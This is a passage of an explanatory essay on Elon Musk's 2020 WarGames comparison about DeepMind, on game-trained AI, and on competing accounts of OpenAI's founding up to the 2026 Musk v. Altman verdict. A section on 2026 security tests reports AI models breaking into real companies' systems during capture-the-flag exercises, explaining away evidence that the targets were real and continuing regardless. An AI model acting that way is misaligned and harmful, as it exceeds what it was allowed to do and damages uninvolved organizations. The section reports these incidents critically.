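In the film, the American military finds in a drill that many of its officers will not launch nuclear missiles when ordered to. It replaces them with a computer that has taught itself strategy by playing games, including endless simulated wars. David Lightman, a teenage hacker looking for unreleased video games, connects to the computer by accident and picks "Global Thermonuclear War", playing the Soviet side. The computer shows the simulated Soviet attack on the screens at military headquarters, and the staff think it is real.

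David hangs up, but the computer goes on playing to win. When he asks it whether this is a game or real, it answers, "What's the difference?" He tracks down its inventor, and together they persuade the general in charge that the incoming missiles don't exist. The computer then starts working out the code to launch real ones. David gets it to play noughts and crosses against itself, and every game is a draw. It runs through all its plans for nuclear war in the same way and finds that none has a winner. It gives up, concluding that "the only winning move is not to play", and suggests a game of chess instead.

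Musk's comparison fits the middle of WarGames. The computer has learned from games, keeps trying to win after the human player has lost interest, and treats a real war as another round. A system trained only to win has no reason to take into account anything the score leaves out, and Musk may have meant only that.

The WarGames comparison fits less well with the first half of Musk's remark, about crushing all humans. The film's computer is dangerous because officials connected it to the missiles, not because it beats anybody, and a mediocre player with the same connection would have been just as dangerous. AlphaZero could only choose moves on a board. Lieser's 2020 summary of the film left out the ending, which is awkward for Musk. The computer saves the world by playing against itself, the way AlphaZero learned chess, until it learns that war is futile.

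### Do skills at games carry over to the world?

A better argument for Musk's worry than the WarGames comparison is that DeepMind's methods depended little on any particular game. AlphaZero used the same algorithm for chess, shogi and Go. MuZero then learned without being given the rules, as a system would have to in the real world. Schrittwieser and colleagues wrote that MuZero might open the way to real-world uses "for which there exists no perfect simulator". Vinyals and colleagues likened StarCraft to driving and robotics, which also require quick decisions on incomplete information. If DeepMind's own researchers expected the methods to carry over, an outsider could reasonably expect the same and worry about where they would lead.

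The usual reply is that games are especially easy settings for AI to learn in. In September 2025 testimony for *Musk v. Altman*, quoted by PC Gamer, Nadella called games "closed worlds" that suit reinforcement learning because "the reward function is clear". He was explaining why laboratories liked games, not answering Musk, and he said he was no gamer, but he was right about the difference. A chess program gets a clear result at the end of each game, and it can play millions more at no risk. A company or an army gets no such score and can't start over after a bad year. MuZero learned without being given the rules, but it still needed a score and 20 billion frames of Atari.

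Sutskever also saw this gap, and wrote to Musk in July 2017 that OpenAI was still missing key ideas, including how a system could use what it understood about one thing to learn another. In the same email he predicted that within three years robotics would be "completely solved" and AIs would consistently win programming competitions. Neither had happened when the three years ended, about two weeks before Musk's interview with Dowd. Based on the evidence in July 2020, success at games was a poor guide to how soon AI would master anything else.

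The inference looks better over a longer period. Reinforcement learning spread far beyond games, and laboratories now use it to train general-purpose models. But those models first learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which supplies much of the knowledge of the world that a game-playing program lacks. Musk was right that the method would matter outside games but probably wrong about how, since game-playing programs did not develop general intelligence simply by getting better at games.

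### The security-test incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI models did something closer to the plot of WarGames than anything DeepMind's systems had done by 2020. From July onwards, several laboratories disclosed that their models had entered real organizations' computer systems during security tests. The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, a kind of game in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a made-up target.

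The most detailed account comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and assessed four such incidents in September 2026. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. Anthropic found that the models pursued the task recklessly and tended to explain away signs that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt to hide what they had done and no aims beyond the exercise.

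The models went wrong in different ways. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the target was real, the model mostly continued, and only unmistakable evidence stopped it. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. An unreleased research model stopped when it realized its mistake, though in most reruns it did not. Anthropic was judging its own products, so its findings call for some caution, but they are unflattering and correct its earlier account. In July it attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, and it now says it relied too heavily on what Claude claimed to believe.

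Google's case came out later. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reported that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, during an exercise run by the testing firm Irregular. The fictional target had the same name as a real company, and again the model had internet access by mistake. Google confirmed the incidents in September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, reported that Google had not disclosed them earlier because "the model acted appropriately". Gemini reportedly stopped once it identified the systems as real, and took no information. Stopping was better than continuing, but "appropriately" is too generous a description because Gemini had already broken in. Neither report mentions Gemini being told that it was in a simulation, so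 Anthropic's findings about Claude may not apply to it.

Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar incidents that summer. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had taken harmful action against real people and organizations in its own tests. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, notes that the institute had given the models internet access on purpose, so accidental access can't explain every case. By 2026, the problem Musk had in mind when he singled out DeepMind was appearing across the industry, and Google was among the last to report it.

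Mythos 5 most closely resembles the computer in *WarGames*, because it treated real systems as part of an exercise and behaved much as if it didn't matter whether they were real. Opus 4.7 is a worse match, because it recognized that its target was real but was wrong about what it was allowed to do. None of these models controlled weapons, and the testers who connected them to the outside world mostly did so by accident, whereas the film's government officials did it as a matter of policy, over the objections of the general in charge. The film's computer gives up because it finds that nobody can win, while Gemini and Anthropic's research model reportedly stopped because they recognized that their targets were real, which the film's computer never does.

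## How the remark fits Musk's accounts of why OpenAI was founded

In the Dowd interview, Musk objected to the kind of AI that DeepMind was building. When he explains why he helped found OpenAI, he mostly talks about who will control AI and whether they take its dangers seriously.

### The reply to Dowd's office in 2016

Musk gave an early explanation on 27 April 2016, when Dowd's office asked him to answer Zuckerberg, who had called his fears "hysterical". Musk replied that every powerful technology is double-edged and that a recent Microsoft chatbot showed how quickly AI could turn "incredibly negative". He said AI's power should therefore not belong to "any one company or person", and concluded, "That is why we created OpenAI." He mentioned neither Google nor DeepMind, although two months earlier he had told colleagues how much stress DeepMind was causing him.

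It is unclear whether the reply reached print at the time. Dowd was working on the subject in 2016, because Dowd (2023) recalls interviewing OpenAI's founders that year at their "makeshift San Francisco headquarters". Her Vanity Fair article followed in 2017. *Elon Musk's Billion-Dollar Crusade to Stop the A.I. Apocalypse*, a blog post by pbokelly (2017), reproduced a passage in which she wrote that Musk would rather build "super-A.I." before anyone else and share it widely than let an elite keep it, even one that included his friends Larry Page and Sergey Brin. So the gist of the reply was public by March 2017, with the added point that OpenAI would have to build the technology first in order to share it.

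Musk had put the same idea in writing on 8 December 2015, three days before OpenAI's launch, when he drafted an opening for the announcement promising that the power of digital intelligence would not be "overly concentrated". Brockman told a prospective recruit that OpenAI wanted to stop AI from turning its owner into a "quadrillion-dollar company" or an all-powerful surveillance state, according to Mother Jones' *The Oligarchy Is Afraid of Itself Too* (2026). Neither man was preparing for a lawsuit, so these statements are better evidence than anything they said later. But both men were recruiting. Musk told Altman that "the whole point" of the announcement was to attract talent, and a noble purpose was one of the few things OpenAI could offer that Google couldn't beat with more money.

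### What he said about OpenAI in 2020

Musk had publicly criticized OpenAI before he spoke to Dowd. In February 2020 the journalist Karen Hao wrote in MIT Technology Review that competitiveness and the need for money had eroded the laboratory's ideals of openness. Musk responded on Twitter that "OpenAI should be more open imo" and that governments should regulate every organization developing advanced AI, "including Tesla", The Irish Times reported. He also wrote that he had "no control & only very limited insight into OpenAI" and that his confidence in its safety was "not high" (Fortune, 2022). Business Insider noted that he singled out Dario Amodei, who then led OpenAI's strategy.

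Five months later he named DeepMind as his top concern. By then OpenAI had given him more to complain about. In March 2019 it had added a profit-making arm that capped investors' returns, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. GPT-3, a language model, followed in June 2020. According to the counterclaims that OpenAI (2025) filed against Musk, it took more than 17,000 times as much computing to develop as the first model in the series.

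Musk knew about the profit-making arm. OpenAI sent him the announcement in advance, and he asked only that it make explicit that he had "no financial interest" in the arm. His silence about OpenAI in the quoted parts of the Dowd interview is therefore weak evidence against his later claim that the change was a betrayal. It is weak because he may have said more than Dowd printed, and he could have been angrier at OpenAI but more afraid of DeepMind. Most likely, he didn't mention OpenAI because he still thought it was too far behind to be dangerous, as he had told its leaders at the end of 2018.

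### A counterweight to Google

Musk began to talk much more about OpenAI's origins after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made it clear that the company was relevant. In December he tweeted that it "was started as open-source & non-profit" and that neither was still true. In February 2023 he wrote that he had meant OpenAI "to serve as a counterweight to Google", as Hetzner (2023) reported in *Elon Musk lashes out at the ChatGPT sensation he helped create*, and complained that Microsoft now effectively controlled it. He had used the word "counterweight" in private emails in 2018, so he didn't invent this explanation after ChatGPT's release.

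He expanded on this in two television interviews that spring, both of which Fortune quotes. He told Tucker Carlson in April that before OpenAI there had been a "unipolar world" in which "Google's DeepMind controlled, like, three-quarters of all AI talent". In May he told CNBC that the founders had looked for "the opposite of Google". Google was closed and sought profit, so OpenAI would be an open-source nonprofit.

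The Carlson interview comes closest to the 2020 remark, since Musk names DeepMind in it. But he was now measuring DeepMind by its share of researchers and said nothing about what its systems could do. His figure for that share is also doubtful. Google had a second large AI laboratory, Google Brain, which was in some ways stronger. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Brain had about 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, and that DeepMind had rented 5,000 of them from Brain for AlphaGo. If Musk feared whoever had the most resources, it would be more accurate to call the rival Google than DeepMind.

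The emails support the part about openness less well. The plan Musk approved in June 2015 included only "an ongoing conversation" about which work to open-source. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation committed it to open-sourcing technology "where applicable", and within a month of the launch Musk agreed that OpenAI would share less as its AI improved. He wasn't firmly attached to the nonprofit form either. On 20 November 2015 he told Altman that it would "probably" be better to have an ordinary company "with a parallel nonprofit". But he was objecting to a muddled plan to pay staff partly in shares of Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman ran, and he still wanted a nonprofit in the arrangement.

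By the time Musk first sued, in early 2024, Microsoft had replaced Google as the company to fear. His lawyers wrote that OpenAI had become Microsoft's "closed-source de facto subsidiary" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). The accusation relied on the idea that openness had been part of the founding bargain.

### The quarrel with Larry Page

Musk also gave Carlson a more personal account of "the reason OpenAI exists at all". He used to stay at Page's house in Palo Alto and talk to him late at night about AI safety. He thought Page didn't take the subject seriously and wanted to build a "digital god" as soon as possible.

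Isaacson gives the fullest version of the argument, which he places at Musk's birthday party in the Napa Valley in 2013. Musk said that without safeguards, machines might replace people or even wipe them out. Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed humans, since that would be the next stage of evolution, and a machine's consciousness might be as valuable as a human's. When Page called him a "specist", someone biased in favour of his own species, Musk answered, "Well, yes, I am pro-human."

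If Page did say this, Musk has two complaints about him and tends to treat them as one. The first is that Page was careless about safety. The second is that Page wouldn't have considered the replacement of humans a loss, which is an ethical disagreement that more care in the laboratory wouldn't have settled.

On 28 April 2026, his first day on the witness stand, Musk told the jury, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'." In *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, Roytburg (2026) reports that Musk now placed the exchange at a 2015 meeting where Page had predicted that AI would bring utopia. Musk also told the jurors that he wanted a future like *Star Trek*, not *Terminator*. He had used *WarGames* to make much the same point in 2020.

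Page may have used the word twice, or Musk may have misremembered the year. If the insult came in 2013, it was about two years before OpenAI was founded, and Musk's first response was to try to keep DeepMind away from Google. If it came in 2015, it could have led to OpenAI's founding only if Page said it before 24 June, when Musk agreed to Altman's outline of the new laboratory. Musk appears to be the main source for both versions, and neither includes Page's side.

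Asked about recruiting in a deposition on 26 September 2025, Musk described the end of his friendship with Page. According to PC Gamer, he called Sutskever the "most crucial recruit" and said that Page, Brin and Hassabis "did everything they could" to keep him. When Sutskever chose OpenAI, Page stopped speaking to Musk. This is compatible with the testimony about the insult. The argument over AI may have helped lead to OpenAI's founding, and OpenAI's hiring of Page's staff then caused the break with Musk.

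Of the explanations, the story about Page has the least in common with what Musk told Dowd. It concerns the opinions of one of Google's founders, and DeepMind could have built the same game-playing programs under an owner who shared Musk's fears.

### Altman's email and OpenAI's answer

Altman's email of 25 May 2015 also makes it hard to accept that OpenAI exists because of a remark by Page. Altman had decided that AI was coming anyway and that someone other than Google should build it first, so he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". Its technology would belong to the world through "some sort of nonprofit", and its staff would earn start-up pay. Musk replied two hours later, "Probably worth a conversation."

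Isaacson writes that Musk took the initiative instead, hosting dinners about how to counter Google, urging President Obama in May 2015 to regulate AI, and turning to Altman when he saw that Obama would do nothing. Musk may well have shaped Altman's thinking before the email. But in the written record, the proposal for a nonprofit competitor to Google came from Altman, who had his own reasons for making it.

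OpenAI's lawyers don't dispute that DeepMind was the competitor. Their counterclaims of April 2025 describe a dinner in July 2015 at which Musk, Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and others discussed whether a new laboratory could catch up with DeepMind and stay competitive. This is one of the few points the two sides agree on, and it is good evidence that DeepMind was on the founders' minds and that Musk didn't add it to the story later.

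OpenAI disputes that Musk cared about the nonprofit. In a December 2024 post, it published messages as evidence that he wanted a profit-making company under his control. According to Brockman's notes of a meeting in July 2017, Musk said that a nonprofit had definitely been right at the start but "may not be the right one now". That September, Zilis reported that he was "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50% to 60% of a new company. He also wanted to be chief executive, and OpenAI recalls him saying on a call that he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. On 15 September his wealth manager registered a company called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., and the talks collapsed five days later.

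This is strong evidence that Musk had no objection in principle to a profit-making OpenAI. It is much weaker evidence of why he helped to start a nonprofit two years earlier, and when the talks failed he told the others to leave or to "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". At the trial, OpenAI's lawyers argued that the company had restructured because it needed to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). Fear of DeepMind thus served as a reason both for founding the nonprofit and for later attaching a business to it.

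Musk's best defense is that he feared concentrated power long before he had an AI company to promote. He wrote his December 2015 draft and his answer to Dowd's office about seven years before he started xAI in March 2023. Even Altman, while calling him "a jerk", told the journalist Kara Swisher, "I think he does really care."

The reply is persuasive for the early explanations. It is less persuasive for the 2020 remark, because by then Musk had tried to buy DeepMind and had left OpenAI saying he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla. It is hardly persuasive for what he told Carlson in April 2023, a month after starting xAI, although an old fear can be sincere and still become commercially useful.

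### The verdict in *Musk v. Altman*

Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and to order the return of up to $134 billion in "ill-gotten gains". On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors in Oakland took less than two hours to find unanimously that he had sued too late. They answered only the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

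FindLaw explains that Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. He filed the federal case in August 2024, so OpenAI argued that he couldn't claim for any harm before August 2021, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk testified that he understood what OpenAI had become only in 2022, when Microsoft was preparing to invest $10 billion. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding, saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it, and dismissed the claims.

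Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality". He is right that it left the main accusation undecided, but it did reject his argument that he sued in time. That finding is understandable, because his 2019 request about the profit-making arm and his February 2020 tweets show that he was following OpenAI's change of course years before he sued.

The verdict didn't settle why the founders created OpenAI. The jurors didn't rule on whether anyone had promised Musk a permanent nonprofit, and they didn't need to decide whether Page had insulted him. They didn't endorse OpenAI's version either. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that they never reached its "unclean hands" defence, the claim that Musk had tried to hire away OpenAI's staff for a competing business. The Decoder at first suggested that OpenAI's argument about Musk's own plans for a profit-making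 company had "apparently caught on with the jury". Its update the next day undercuts that, because the verdict form shows answers only about timing.

Musk immediately said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The judge hinted that an appeal would be difficult, according to Fortune (2026). Despite The Decoder's headline, Musk had announced an appeal in May but not filed one, and in late July he still intended to file. It is unclear whether he had done so by December 2026.

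It is also unclear whether either side used the Dowd interview. Neither The Decoder nor The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) mentions it, but the trial involved hundreds of pieces of evidence. The interview would probably have made little difference, because Musk's quoted remarks about DeepMind aren't about OpenAI's structure or when he learned of it, and the judge had made clear early on that she didn't want a debate about the dangers of AI.

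### Second thoughts in July 2026

Two months after the verdict, and about six years after the Dowd interview, Musk told The Economist that his plan may have backfired. The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026) reports that he again gave Google's near-total hold on AI as his reason for backing OpenAI. But some of OpenAI's leaders had left to found Anthropic, which also became a leading AI company, and he thought the overall effect had been to speed up the race. He described Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a principled man who worries about AI's future. Musk had singled out Amodei in February 2020 when he doubted OpenAI's commitment to safety.

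His regret is reasonable, and the problem was there from the start. A laboratory can counterbalance DeepMind only if it is nearly as good, and trying to get that good gives DeepMind a reason to hurry. Altman had already accepted this in his email, where he assumed that nobody could stop AI. Musk also encouraged this race whenever he told OpenAI to pay more, hire faster or raise billions.

The plan partly worked by the standard of Musk's 2016 reply, because Google no longer dominates AI as it did in 2015, but power is hardly "widely distributed". Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the trial showed how much still depends on "a remarkably small group of powerful tech figures".

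Musk also proposed to The Economist that leading laboratories get a week or two to examine each other's models before release, because competitors have a strong incentive to report faults. The proposal resembles an idea from the 2015 dinner where, by Isaacson's account, he and Altman decided that many competing systems would keep one another in check. It would also come closer to addressing the concern he described to Dowd. If the danger lies in the nature of the AI, a second laboratory building the same kind would not reduce it, but an outside inspection might at least find it.
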